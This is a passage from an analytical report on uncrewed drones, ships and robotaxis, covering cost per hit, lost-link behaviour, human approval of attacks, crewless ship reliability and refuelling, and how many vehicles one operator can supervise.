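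A $1,000 drone that hits 15% of the time costs about $6,700 per hit. If software adds an assumed $200 to the price and raises the hit rate to 75%, the cost per hit falls to $1,600. A fibre-optic drone at an assumed $1,500 would have to hit 94% of the time to match that. Armies therefore have a strong economic reason to prefer software, even where fibre works.

Hit rates from the front combine different drones, crews, targets and weather, so they do not isolate the effect of the software. Bondar's starting rate is also lower than Watling and Reynolds's estimate, which implies that 20% to 40% of drones arrived. But if the software only doubled a 30% hit rate to 60%, it would still reduce the cost per hit, from about $3,300 for the basic model to $2,000 for a $1,200 drone with the software.

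Hammond's favourite example of cheap drones is Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025. He said about 117 drones, worth around $1,000 each, did some $7 billion of damage. The drones would have cost $117,000 in total, but that leaves out the long preparation and the trucks that carried them into Russia, and the damage figure is Ukraine's own. By any plausible estimate the raid still cost far less than the damage it did, though its success depended at least as much on the trucks as on the software.

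Software can finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen. At 100 km an hour, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and nobody can call it back if the link is lost. An artillery shell cannot be recalled at any point in its flight either, but the comparison weakens as the drone's final stretch gets longer. Over 2 km, the drone flies alone for more than a minute, and in that time the target may drive into a village or the software may start following the wrong vehicle. Russia's V2U drone reportedly leaves much more to software, because no person chooses the target.

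### Return, wait or continue

Designers can program a vehicle to respond to a lost link in three basic ways, which can be combined. A large surveillance drone, for example, might circle for a while in case the signal returns, then fly home.

| Response | What the software must do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | Know its position, find a safe route, land or dock | The mission fails, and an enemy may follow the vehicle or mislead it |
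| Wait | Hold a safe position and watch its fuel or battery | The vehicle becomes an easy target or runs out of energy |
| Continue | Carry out the rest of the plan | The plan may rest on old information |

Returning home depends on the vehicle's ability to determine its position. An enemy that can jam the control link can often jam satellite positioning too, or send false signals. Iran said it captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011 by cutting its link and feeding it false position signals. American officials blamed a malfunction. Waiting is much more practical for a Ghost Shark on the seabed than for a small drone with a few minutes of battery left. A submarine that is out of contact most of the time has to continue its mission by default.

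A vehicle that loses its link can return, wait or continue to its next waypoint. All three require software to navigate, avoid collisions and cope with faults. Without that software, the vehicle may be lost as soon as the link fails, and may hurt somebody. Unreliable links are therefore a good reason to give vehicles this much autonomy, but none of these responses requires a vehicle to attack anything.

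The hard case is a mission whose only purpose is to attack. Suppose a Ghost Shark is waiting outside an enemy port when a warship comes out, and that it needs 20 minutes to rise, raise a mast, report and receive an answer. At 15 knots, the warship will be 9 km further away by then. According to The Strategist, the Ghost Shark is much too slow to manoeuvre for a torpedo attack, but it could launch its Altius drones. *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes a video of its 12-tube launcher and two deployable masts. A drone can use radio once it is in the air, so a suitable relay could let an operator choose the target after the launch.

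Almost any link could carry the order, since "attack" or "hold fire" takes only a few bits. The information a commander needs to choose between them is harder to send. If the vehicle can send only "warship, 90% certain", a commander who approves an attack is relying almost entirely on the software's classification.

Mines also need no contact with an operator. People choose where and when to lay them, and a sensor then sets each one off. This form of attack is very old and needs no artificial intelligence. A commander can likewise approve a fixed target, such as a radar station, before a vehicle leaves, although the law still applies to an attack that nobody can stop. In both cases a person makes the main choice in advance, which works less well for a target that moves among civilian ships or vehicles.

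The inequality for remote control applies to attacks as well as to fishing nets, but missing the deadline to approve an attack lets the target escape rather than leaving the vehicle stuck. Holding fire is nearly always possible, and the harm from waiting depends on the target. The main exception is self-defence, because a ship that waits for permission to shoot down a missile may sink. Even then, the case for firing without permission is weaker for an uncrewed vehicle than for a crewed one, especially if the vehicle is attritable.

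If every vehicle in a fleet must hold fire when it loses contact with its operator, widespread jamming could disarm the whole fleet. How serious that would be depends on how many attacks commanders could save by other means. In a hypothetical set of 100 attack missions, 30 lose contact before anyone has approved a target in flight. If 12 of those were against fixed targets that a commander could have approved before launch, and fibre-optic cable or a relay could have kept another 8 in contact, only 10 would still need software to choose the target. The military case for letting software choose rests on those 10 missions, and has to be weighed against the chance that it would choose wrongly on some of them.

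## Running a ship without a crew

A small attack drone that loses its link has to operate on its own for a minute or two, but a ship crossing an ocean may have to run for weeks in salt water and bad weather without the daily upkeep a crew would normally provide. Long voyages are therefore a good test of whether software can replace a crew and which of the crew's jobs need something other than software.

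| Job | What machines do | How designers reduce the work | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying the collision rules | Track other vessels, turn or slow down | Plan routes away from traffic | Unclear encounters, radio calls |
| Maintaining engines | Detect faults, switch to spares | Duplicate machinery | Repairs in port |
| Refuelling | Receive the hose, in trials | Large tanks, slow cruising | Crew on the supply ship; on some vessels, sailors who climb aboard |
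| Fighting fire and flooding | Release gas, run pumps | Small sealed compartments | Patching a hull, dealing with a fire that restarts |
| Resisting boarding | Raise the alarm, lock the controls | No wheel, cabins or passageways | Sending help, deciding on force |

### Obeying the collision rules

Ships follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs. When two powered vessels are on crossing courses, the vessel that has the other on its right must keep clear. The other vessel should hold its course and speed until the first is plainly not getting out of the way.

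Much of this is geometry, which software handles well. If r is the other vessel's position relative to one's own and v is its relative velocity, then

time to closest approach: t = −(r · v)/|v|²

distance at that moment: |r + vt|

Suppose an uncrewed vessel is heading north at 12 knots. A freighter 4 nautical miles to the north and 4 to the east is heading west at the same speed. If neither turns, they will collide in 20 minutes. The freighter is on the right, so the uncrewed vessel has to keep clear. If it turns 30 degrees to the right at once, it will pass behind the freighter with about 1.5 nautical miles to spare.

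Other encounters take more judgement. Powered vessels must usually give way to sailing boats and to trawlers with their nets out, so the software has to recognise both by their shape in daylight and their lights at night. The steering rules mostly describe meetings between two vessels. When three meet, a ship may have to hold its course for one and turn for another. The regulations also require good seamanship and let a ship depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, and both are hard to write as code.

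Leidos, the company that built Sea Hunter and Seahawk, has the longest record of autonomous operation. In Seapower's *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026), the company claims more than 200,000 nautical miles and 14,000 hours across its vessels and software. Sea Hunter covered over 2,000 of those miles between Pearl Harbor and San Diego. The company also says Seahawk can follow the collision rules, stay out of restricted areas and keep to its route without GPS.

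Distance traveled is a poor measure of how well an uncrewed ship avoids other vessels, because it can cross a stretch of the Pacific and meet almost none. The number of close encounters, and how often a person had to step in, would be more informative. Accidents can also happen in quiet water. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a small drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California and a second one had hit its side and run over its deck.

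### A ship designed never to carry people

Engines are a bigger obstacle to running a ship without a crew than traffic is. In remarks published by TWZ, Greg Avicola, who manages DARPA's No Manning Required Ship programme, splits the problem of autonomy into the software and the platform it runs on. His programme concentrates on the platform. Its vessel, the USX-1 Defiant, is 180 feet (55 metres) long and weighs 240 tonnes unloaded. According to Naval Technology's *NOMARS Programme, US*, it can carry up to 60 tonnes of payload, work in waves of about 2.5 to 4 metres, and survive waves twice that height.

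DARPA's one firm rule was that nobody would ever be aboard at sea, even during refuelling. Serco, which won the contract, used software to generate millions of possible designs. It chose one with a simple hull that yacht and tug yards can build and repair. At the christening, Avicola said the ship is "no wider than she must be to fit the largest piece of hardware" (DARPA, 2025).

Serco planned for machinery to break and stay broken at sea, since the ship would have no engineers aboard to repair it. DARPA's *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022) calls this "graceful degradation". The ship has several generators, large batteries, and propulsion units in pods. Machines can fail over time, but enough should still work after a year at sea for the ship to do its job at 15 knots or more. Workers in port then replace whole modules.

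Ryan Maatta, an engineering manager at Serco, put the target at 90% reliability over a year at sea, according to Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant*. One natural reading is that nine ships in ten would finish the year without a mission-ending failure. That is a demanding target. If a ship depends on 20 systems and each has a 90% chance of lasting the year, the chance that all 20 last is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. For the whole ship to reach 90%, each system needs a chance of about 99.5%.

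Spare machinery brings that within reach. Suppose a ship needs two generators and carries four, each with an 80% chance of lasting the year. The chance that at least two are still running at the end is

1 − (0.2⁴ + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³) ≈ 97%

A ship that needs two working generators and carries no spares would have a 64% chance of keeping both running. With five generators, the chance that at least two keep running rises to just over 99%. But this assumes that the generators fail independently, and dirty fuel or a software fault could stop all five.

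Defiant's trials have so far been much shorter than a year. DARPA's log of the trials, *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, records that the ship first sailed from Washington state to Port Hueneme in California in September 2025, covering more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days. The ship reached nearly 20 knots there, and its software took it in and out of harbour and docked it several times. It then covered another 1,000 nautical miles before returning to port at Long Beach, less than four weeks after setting out. DARPA had planned a three-month demonstration in 2022.

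Engineers spent the winter making changes "to improve reliability and robustness", which suggests the trials had exposed weaknesses. The ship returned to the water in February 2026, and by late March it was in final acceptance trials for its navigation and machinery-control software.

The ship's power supply is still changing. The Office of Naval Research is paying for trials of four 200-kilowatt generators that should need little maintenance, according to Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform* (2026). In November the boat builder Arc announced that it would supply a new electrical system, which can recover from some faults by itself and lets operators start the high-voltage equipment remotely, a job that used to require a technician. According to Arc's statement in Seapower's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), the ship can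 stay at sea for up to 90 days, while DARPA's goal is a year. At a constant failure rate, a ship with a 90% chance of lasting 90 days has only about a 65% chance of lasting a year.

Even a flawless year by one ship would be weak evidence that it meets the target. A ship that just meets the target has a 5% chance of going 28 years without a mission-ending failure, since 0.9²⁸ is about 0.05. A builder who wanted to be 95% sure of the target would therefore need about 28 ship-years without such a failure, which only a fleet could accumulate quickly. Leidos's 14,000 hours come to 1.6 ship-years, spread over many voyages with repairs in between.

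### Refuelling at sea

Defiant also has to take on fuel to stay out for a year. Its range is 7,000 nautical miles, according to Naval Technology. At an assumed 10 knots, it would cover that distance in 29 days, so it would have to refuel about a dozen times in a year of steady sailing.

When a ship refuels at sea, its sailors normally catch a line, haul the hose across and connect it. The Navy still does it this way with its older uncrewed vessels. Sailors had to board Seahawk when the destroyer USS Chafee refuelled it on 11 September 2026 (Barrett, *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling*, 2026). Moving people onto a small, rolling vessel puts them at considerable risk, even though uncrewed vessels are meant to keep sailors out of danger.

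On Defiant, a receiving station takes the line and the fuel probe with nobody there to handle them. The September 2025 trial used water instead of fuel, and the supply ship's crew did their usual work. The trial showed that the method can work, but the ship would have to refuel this way many times over a year, often in worse weather. If each of twelve refuellings had a 1% chance of ending the voyage, the combined chance would be 11%, more than the whole 10% allowance for failure.

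### Fire, flooding and boarders

Taking people off a ship makes some fires easier to fight. Many ships protect their engine rooms with carbon dioxide, which smothers a fire and can kill anyone inside, so the crew has to check that everyone is out before releasing it. With nobody aboard, software can release it within seconds. An uncrewed ship also has no galley or bedding to catch fire.

Designers can limit flooding in a similar way. Early in Defiant's programme, they considered smaller air-filled spaces, according to Naval Technology. These leave less room for water. A hull without passageways also avoids the risk of water spreading through a door left open.

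People are much more useful when the damage is something the designers did not expect. After suicide bombers blew a hole in the destroyer USS Cole in 2000, its crew spent days keeping it afloat with pumps, patches and improvised repairs. No automated system can do much of that. DARPA's log includes no fire or flooding test on Defiant. The ship's large batteries are a particular concern because battery fires can restart hours after they seem to be out. A shipping company carrying other people's goods has less freedom than a navy to accept the occasional loss of a cheap vessel.

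Having no crew also has both advantages and disadvantages when someone boards the ship. DARPA lists resistance to tampering among Defiant's intended advantages. Boarders have no wheel to steer with, and pirates can't take hostages, who are often worth more to them than the ship. But intruders can still tow the vessel away. In 2022 an Iranian ship took a small US Navy sail drone in tow in the Gulf and let it go after an American patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. The drone could not resist, so its recovery depended on how close the American crews were.

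### The case for leaving room for a crew

DARPA wants to reduce the need for optionally crewed vessels. The best argument for doing so is that accommodating a crew compromises the ship's design as well as adding cost. Passageways make the hull wider and harder to push through the water, and ventilated cabins prevent designers from sealing most of the ship. Worse, builders may leave unreliable machinery in place because someone can always go along to look after it.

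The opposing case rests on how navies use these vessels. Because sailors could board Seahawk, it could refuel from a destroyer that had no special equipment. A crew can take a vessel through a crowded port whose authorities do not yet trust the software. The crew can also ride along during trials of a new software version, ready to take over, and repair small faults that would otherwise end the trial.

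Optional crewing helps much less in a mid-ocean breakdown, because no crew is aboard when it happens. Almost all its value comes from occasions that the owner can plan. If accommodation adds 10% to the price of a $40 million vessel, the ability to put people aboard would justify the extra $4 million by saving one vessel in ten, or by preventing delays that cost as much. That seems plausible for a first generation of ships whose software and machinery are still changing, and less so for a mature design. A navy could sensibly buy some optionally crewed vessels now and stop once ships like Defiant have proved able to refuel and survive without anyone coming aboard.

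### The Navy's order for thirty vessels

The US Navy has moved from prototypes to a production order. On 29 September 2026 it announced that it would buy 30 medium unmanned surface vessels, ten each from Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic. The total price is $1.2 billion, an average of $40 million per vessel, and the first vessel should arrive before the end of September 2027. Congress had set aside $2.1 billion in 2025 for developing and buying such vessels.

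Seven companies took part in the tests at sea. Ceder, in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026), lists Leidos among the four that did not win a production contract, despite its long record with Sea Hunter and Seahawk. According to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026), the abilities tested included perceiving the surroundings, navigating under the collision rules, and completing a long mission.

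These are sensible things to test, but the announcement included no scores and did not specify how long a "long" mission was. The U.S. Navy (2026) had named the seven companies on 29 May, so the whole test phase lasted at most four months, which is too short to show that any vessel would last a year. The Navy has bought the vessels partly to find out whether they will. If all 30 spent half of each year at sea, they would accumulate 28 ship-years in a little under two years.

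Saronic's vessel, the Marauder, is as long as Defiant but can carry 150 tonnes, with a top speed above 25 knots and a range of up to 5,400 nautical miles, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026). Saronic designed it for autonomy from the start. The Navy's announcement gave a purchase price but no running cost, so the gap GAO found in the Navy's earlier plans remains.

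The first deployment with a carrier group came before any of these vessels had been delivered. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, said that the Theodore Roosevelt carrier strike group had deployed on 8 October with a medium uncrewed vessel. "Imagine having more guns out there," he added (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*). The Navy would not tell Vincent which vessel it was, but it was probably Seahawk, which Leidos had already named in its September statement. Cao's remark described an ambition, since the Navy has not disclosed whether the vessel is armed.

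### If the commanding ship is lost

An uncrewed vessel in a carrier group may be controlled from a destroyer or the carrier itself, which an enemy would try to sink first. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* asks what happens to the vessel if the controlling ship is sunk. The Navy has not published enough about the deployment for outsiders to answer.

Leidos says that Seahawk can switch to other communication paths, which solves part of the problem. Somebody must also have the authority, equipment and trained operators to take over. The simplest arrangement is to list before departure who takes command if contact is lost, with a second ship next in line and then a shore centre. If the vessel receives nothing from its commander for a set time, it accepts orders from the next on the list.

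But the vessel cannot determine whether its command ship has sunk, is being jammed, or is keeping radio silence to hide. If the first ship regains contact after a second has taken over, the vessel could receive contradictory orders. One remedy is to number each transfer of command and have the vessel reject any order with an older number. The codes that prove a command ship's identity also need protection, because an enemy who recovered them from an abandoned ship could use them to command the vessel.

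When command of a vessel changes, the safer default is to transfer navigation automatically and keep the weapons locked until the new commander has confirmed the situation. The new commander may know enough to bring the vessel back to the group without knowing which nearby ships are hostile.

Distance makes every part of this harder. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, warned in October that the successes of uncrewed systems in Ukraine would be hard to repeat across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific, according to Shephard. That crossing takes two weeks at 15 knots. A Marauder that achieved its full stated range would arrive with fuel for only another 400 nautical miles. It would need a supply ship almost immediately, and losing that ship could disable the Marauder just as losing its commander could.

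### Why earlier programmes stalled

The Navy has announced ambitious plans for uncrewed ships before, and few of those vessels reached the fleet. GAO interviewed more than 200 officials and blamed the Navy's organisation. Senior leaders had known for over a decade that they needed to change how they bought these systems, but they kept moving to other jobs before the changes were complete.

Another problem was that uncrewed ships and submarines competed for funds with their crewed counterparts, and the money usually went to the large established programmes. Sensors and navigation software that could have served all the uncrewed vehicles had no strong advocate, because each office concentrated on its own.

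The Navy also set detailed requirements for its Large Unmanned Surface Vessel and its largest uncrewed submarine before it knew what the technology could do. That approach works tolerably for a conventional hull, but a vehicle that depends on software can take years to arrive and already be out of date. GAO recommended building and testing in short cycles, as leading companies do, and managing all the uncrewed systems together.

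In late 2025 the Navy moved about 200 projects from 25 offices into one new organisation, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*. The 30-vessel purchase reflects the new approach, because companies had to bring a working vessel to the tests without first receiving Navy development money. This approach addresses GAO's complaint about requirements fairly well.

The complaint about leadership is harder to dismiss. The Maritime Executive notes that the Navy set up two offices for all its uncrewed systems in 2015 and closed both within a few years. Rebecca Gassler led the new organisation when it began, and in October 2026 Cao announced that Christopher Miller would head it. One change of leader proves nothing, but it is the kind of turnover GAO described.

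GAO's explanation is also incomplete. Better management would have brought more money and quicker decisions, but engineers would still have had to build engines that run for months without maintenance. Defiant had steady backing from DARPA and a single clear purpose, but still needed a winter of repairs and changes after about 2,100 nautical miles at sea.

### Merchant ships and the remote master

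Shipping companies face the same machinery problems but are less willing to lose ships. The IMO's code for autonomous cargo ships is still voluntary, and the IMO intends to learn from the first approved vessels before making it mandatory.

A remote master is still responsible for the whole ship and must be able to intervene. The master should be aboard whenever anyone else is, so an owner who keeps two engineers on the ship to look after the machinery must keep the master there too. Removing the crew a few at a time therefore saves less than it seems to, because the master can work from shore only once no engineers remain aboard.

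A master also has a duty under international law to help people in distress at sea. This is possible without a crew. According to Vincent, the US Navy used a Corsair, Saronic's 24-foot uncrewed boat, to rescue the pilot and gunner of a helicopter that had come down in the Strait of Hormuz. But a Corsair sits low in the water, so a person can climb onto it. A large cargo ship has steel sides many metres high, and without a crew, nobody could lower a ladder or treat the injured. The ship could still report the position, stay nearby and perhaps release a life raft.

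The *Yara Birkeland* shows that removing a ship's crew may be slow even on an easy route. The Norwegian fertiliser company Yara ordered this battery-powered ship to carry up to 120 containers from its factory at Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik, a sheltered trip of about 14 km. In 2017 the company expected the ship to sail fully autonomously by 2020, but it entered commercial service in 2022 with a crew of five, which Yara has since reportedly cut to three.

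The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that the ship would cost $25 million, about three times as much as a conventional one of its size, and that its backers expected it to cut yearly operating costs by up to 90%. If each of the five crew posts requires two employees at an assumed $100,000 per person, removing all five would save $1 million a year. Wage savings alone would therefore take about 17 years to cover the extra $17 million, even if supervision from shore cost nothing. With three people still aboard, it would take more than 40 years.

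The *Yara Birkeland* could still be a good investment. Much of its extra price was for batteries and electric drive, which save fuel, and Yara also wanted the ship to replace 40,000 truck journeys a year on local roads. The ship is better evidence for electric shipping on short routes than for savings on crews.

### Why the largest ships gain least

Crew costs rise much more slowly than ship size. The table compares two imaginary container ships, using round, illustrative numbers.

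| | Large ocean-going ship | Small coastal ship |
|---|---|---|
| Containers carried | 15,000 | 120 |
| Crew, per day | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Other running costs, per day | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Fuel, per day | $60,000 | $2,500 |
| Purchase and finance, per day | $40,000 | $2,500 |
| Crew share of the total | 4.5% | 26% |
| Crew cost per container, per day | $0.33 | $21 |

Removing the crew would save the large ship's owner 33 cents per container per day, minus the cost of operating without them, which could be large. Most large cargo ships have a single main engine, and many burn heavy fuel that must be heated and cleaned before use. Engineers look after the engine and fuel equipment throughout the voyage. A cleaner fuel would need less attention, but if the ship burned 100 tonnes a day and the new fuel cost $150 a tonne more, the owner would pay an extra $15,000 a day, three times the cost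 of the crew.

The owner would also be risking far more property to save those wages. If the large ship is worth $150 million and each container with its cargo is worth $50,000, a sinking would destroy $900 million of property. The crew costs about $1.8 million a year, so an increase of 0.2 percentage points in the yearly chance of losing the ship would cancel the saving. For a small ship worth $10 million, with $6 million of cargo, it would take an increase of 5.7 points.

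Small vessels are the better candidates, then, but paying operators on shore can use up much of the savings. Staffing one console around the clock takes five people, who would cost roughly $1,400 a day at $100,000 a year each. If every small ship needed its own operator, this would use up more than half of the $2,500 saved on the crew.

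## How many vehicles one operator can supervise

If an operator ashore watched five small coastal ships instead of one, each ship's share of the console's cost would fall from $1,400 a day to $280. The labour that remote operation saves therefore depends on the *operator-to-vehicle ratio*, the number of operators on duty per vehicle in use. One operator for five vehicles is a ratio of 1:5.

If an operator costs w an hour and supervises N vehicles, then

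operator cost per vehicle-hour = w/N

An operator who costs $60 an hour adds $60 per vehicle-hour when supervising one vehicle, $12 with five and $3 with twenty. Going from one vehicle to five saves $48 per vehicle-hour, but going from five to twenty saves only $9. A small increase in accidents can cancel that $9 saving. If operators with twenty vehicles had one extra $1 million accident every 100,000 vehicle-hours, those accidents would cost $10 per vehicle-hour.

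### Neglect time and interaction time

The usual estimate of N comes from research on ground robots at Brigham Young University. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. They began with the share of a person's time that a single robot takes up. Suppose the robot runs acceptably for a time NT without attention (its neglect time), and each intervention then takes a time IT (its interaction time). The robot takes up IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time, so the number of robots that would fill all of it is

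N = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

A vehicle that runs alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up a tenth of an operator's time, so one operator could supervise ten. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains that while the first vehicle runs alone, the operator has time to help nine others for a minute each before the first needs help again.

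Crandall and colleagues present this number as an upper bound for identical vehicles that do not depend on one another. For a mixed group, they check whether each vehicle can run alone long enough for the operator to help all the others, so one vehicle that needs frequent help can limit the size of the whole group. If that vehicle runs alone for only two minutes at a time and every intervention takes a minute, the operator can supervise only two others, however reliable they are.

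A high N is not always worth having. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing a robot down. If the vehicles in the example moved at half speed and met obstacles half as often, NT would double to 18 minutes and N would rise to 19. But 19 vehicles at half speed do no more work than ten at full speed, and the owner has to buy nine more.

Interaction time is also hard to shorten, because the operator spends most of it thinking. The operator has to recall what the vehicle was doing, work out what has gone wrong and choose a remedy. Each added vehicle gives the operator more to remember, which tends to lengthen interaction time. Neglect time also depends partly on the operator, since people who don't trust a vehicle intervene before they need to.

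### Time spent waiting

The estimate of ten vehicles leaves no room for delay. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting for help, WT:

N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With two minutes of waiting, the ten vehicles become 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. The formula counts both delays as lost operator time. That is reasonable for unnoticed problems, because Cummings and Mitchell counted that delay only while the operator was doing nothing else. But it overstates the loss when a vehicle waits for a busy operator, who is using that time to get another vehicle moving again.

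A standard queueing calculation shows how the delays build up. The table uses the same vehicles, which still average nine minutes of running and one minute of help, but both times now vary at random. The calculation assumes that the operator notices every request immediately.

| Vehicles | Share of time operator is busy | Average wait | Vehicles running at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 21 seconds | 3.5 |
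| 7 | 64% | 58 seconds | 5.7 |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes | 7.5 |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 10 minutes | 9.0 |

With ten vehicles, the average wait is two minutes, and a quarter of the fleet is standing still. Adding ten more would raise the average number working by only 1.5. Seven is a more sensible limit for these vehicles, especially since several studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that operators perform significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time.

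Operators can respond much faster by sharing a fleet. If ten operators each look after their own seven vehicles, a vehicle waits almost a minute on average, even though another operator may be free. If all ten answer requests from all 70 vehicles, the average wait falls below five seconds. However, an operator may then know nothing about a vehicle before receiving its request.

### When every vehicle needs help at once

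These averages hold only if vehicles get into trouble independently. A storm, a failed phone network or a power cut can affect all of them at once. If ten vehicles stop at the same moment and each needs a minute of help from the same operator, the last one waits nine minutes, even if the operator was idle beforehand. A company that staffs for average demand will have too few operators when this happens.

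In San Francisco, robotaxis (taxis driven by software, with nobody at the wheel) have asked for help faster than staff could respond. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reported that traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during power outages had brought the cars under public scrutiny. The robotaxi company Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during a large blackout in December 2025. But many of the cars asked staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the backlog of requests left some waiting in the road, adding to the congestion.

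A blackout is worse than a single burst of requests because a car may need help again at the next junction. If 500 cars each needed a 30-second check every two minutes, they would keep 125 people busy for as long as the power was out. The company could call in more staff, take cars off the road or let the cars cross dark junctions without a check. Only the last works within seconds, so the software has to be good enough to handle a blackout as well as an average day.

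When several vehicles run into trouble at once, the harm is smaller if one order can solve the problem for all of them. An operator can tell twenty drones to return to base as quickly as one, and that is enough if they can all land safely without further help.

### What experiments have found

Cummings and Mitchell reviewed earlier simulations and found that one person could control one to twelve aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on how much the software did. Their own experiment measured how time was spent. Twelve people, most of them in the armed forces or in officer training, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking enemy air defences. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated a drone on real missions. After at least 90 minutes of training, each completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with thirteen.

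The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes, while the participants changed the plans and, in most versions, ordered the aircraft to arm and fire. Four groups of three had different amounts of computer support:

- a table of times and targets;
- the same information as a coloured timeline;
- a timeline that also marked busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule;
- a timeline with software that armed and fired by itself unless the participant objected within 30 seconds.

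Problems that participants had not noticed caused most of the waiting time, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in the queue. Including the measured waits in the prediction cut the number of aircraft per operator by 36% to 67%, depending on the type of support. The same reduction would lower the example of ten vehicles to between three and six.

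The version that suggested schedule changes did worst in the harder session. Participants kept trying to perfect the schedule and missed what the aircraft were doing. Even with software that armed and fired by itself, the predicted number of aircraft one operator could supervise fell by 36%. Each group had only three people, so the ranking of the four versions could easily change in a larger study. The finding that people overlook vehicles in trouble is more secure because it appeared in every group.

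Better software on the vehicle seems to help. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) compared a robot that could plan for itself with one that could not. The estimated fan-out was 2.30 with planning and 1.66 without, so the robot took up about 43% of a person's time instead of 60%. Because an operator can only supervise a whole number of robots, the planning software raises the limit from one to two in practice.

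Simpler tasks allow larger groups. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, described how to measure the number of robots one person can supervise by adding robots until the extra ones stop helping. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit levelled off at about eight robots in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task, but it also found tasks with no such plateau. A search for two targets can use only two robots well, regardless of who operates them.

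Operators can supervise far more vehicles if they command them in groups. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military swarms, cites earlier work in which one person commanded eight to twelve robots. It explains that effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when each needs its own orders, and that sending one command to several robots reduces the time spent on each. If a one-minute order serves five vehicles, IT falls to 12 seconds per vehicle and the basic formula gives N = 46. But this works only while all five need the same order at the same time.

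The largest field test of this idea was DARPA's OFFSET programme. In exercises at Fort Campbell in 2021, one commander directed a swarm of more than 100 ground and air robots by assigning tasks to groups of them. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues used body sensors to estimate the commanders' workload, which repeatedly passed the study's threshold for overload, but only for short periods. A team was also on hand to keep the robots working and safe, so the exercises showed only that one person can command a large swarm with that support.

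Supervising more vehicles can be tiring even when it is manageable. In *From One to Many* (2024), people interacting with a robot swarm found the task harder and became more emotionally aroused when more of the robots were active. The added difficulty was particularly noticeable in longer sessions, so short trials may overestimate what an operator can do for a whole shift.

Recent studies still use the fan-out formula to choose how many machines to test. *FleetScape* (July 2026) presents a mixed-reality display for supervising inspection drones. In preliminary trials, the pilot had to attend to each drone about once every 263 seconds, to launch it after charging, change its route, or take manual control after a collision warning or a loss of satellite positioning. Taking manual control lasted about 38 seconds, including five seconds for the pilot to understand the situation. If every interaction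 took that long, one pilot could handle about seven drones. The researchers chose fleets of five, ten and fifteen for the main study, so on that assumption only the fleet of five would leave the pilot spare time.

*Reverse to Advance* (July 2026) estimates that helping ten robots that are learning to handle objects such as a test tube or a brush would take between 8.5% and 31% of one person's time, depending on the object. The researchers measured one robot and multiplied by ten, and they warn that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. If the robots ran into trouble independently, two or more would need help at once about 4% of the time in the hardest case, but robots running the same faulty software would not be independent.

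A fighter pilot has much less time to supervise uncrewed aircraft than a full-time operator does. If flying the fighter leaves a fifth of the pilot's attention free, the pilot could supervise two aircraft where a full-time operator could supervise ten. The US Air Force also assumed two Collaborative Combat Aircraft per fighter for planning in 2023. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an uncrewed MQ-20 jet in flight. The test demonstrated the connection and the controls, but because it involved only one uncrewed aircraft, it could not show how many a pilot could direct in combat.

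### Driving a car remotely or answering its questions

In *remote driving*, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates. This takes their full attention, so N is one while they are driving. In *remote assistance*, software keeps driving, and the person answers a question, such as whether a road is closed, or suggests a route, such as a way round a parked lorry. One person can assist many vehicles because most of them need no help at any given moment.

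The best public evidence on how companies use remote staff comes from an investigation by US Senator Edward Markey. In early 2026, six companies that develop self-driving cars and Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered his questions in letters. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, which is the figure an outsider would need to estimate neglect time.

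Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff do not drive vehicles remotely. Tesla, which began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, allows remote driving as a last resort. Staff can take over only when the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

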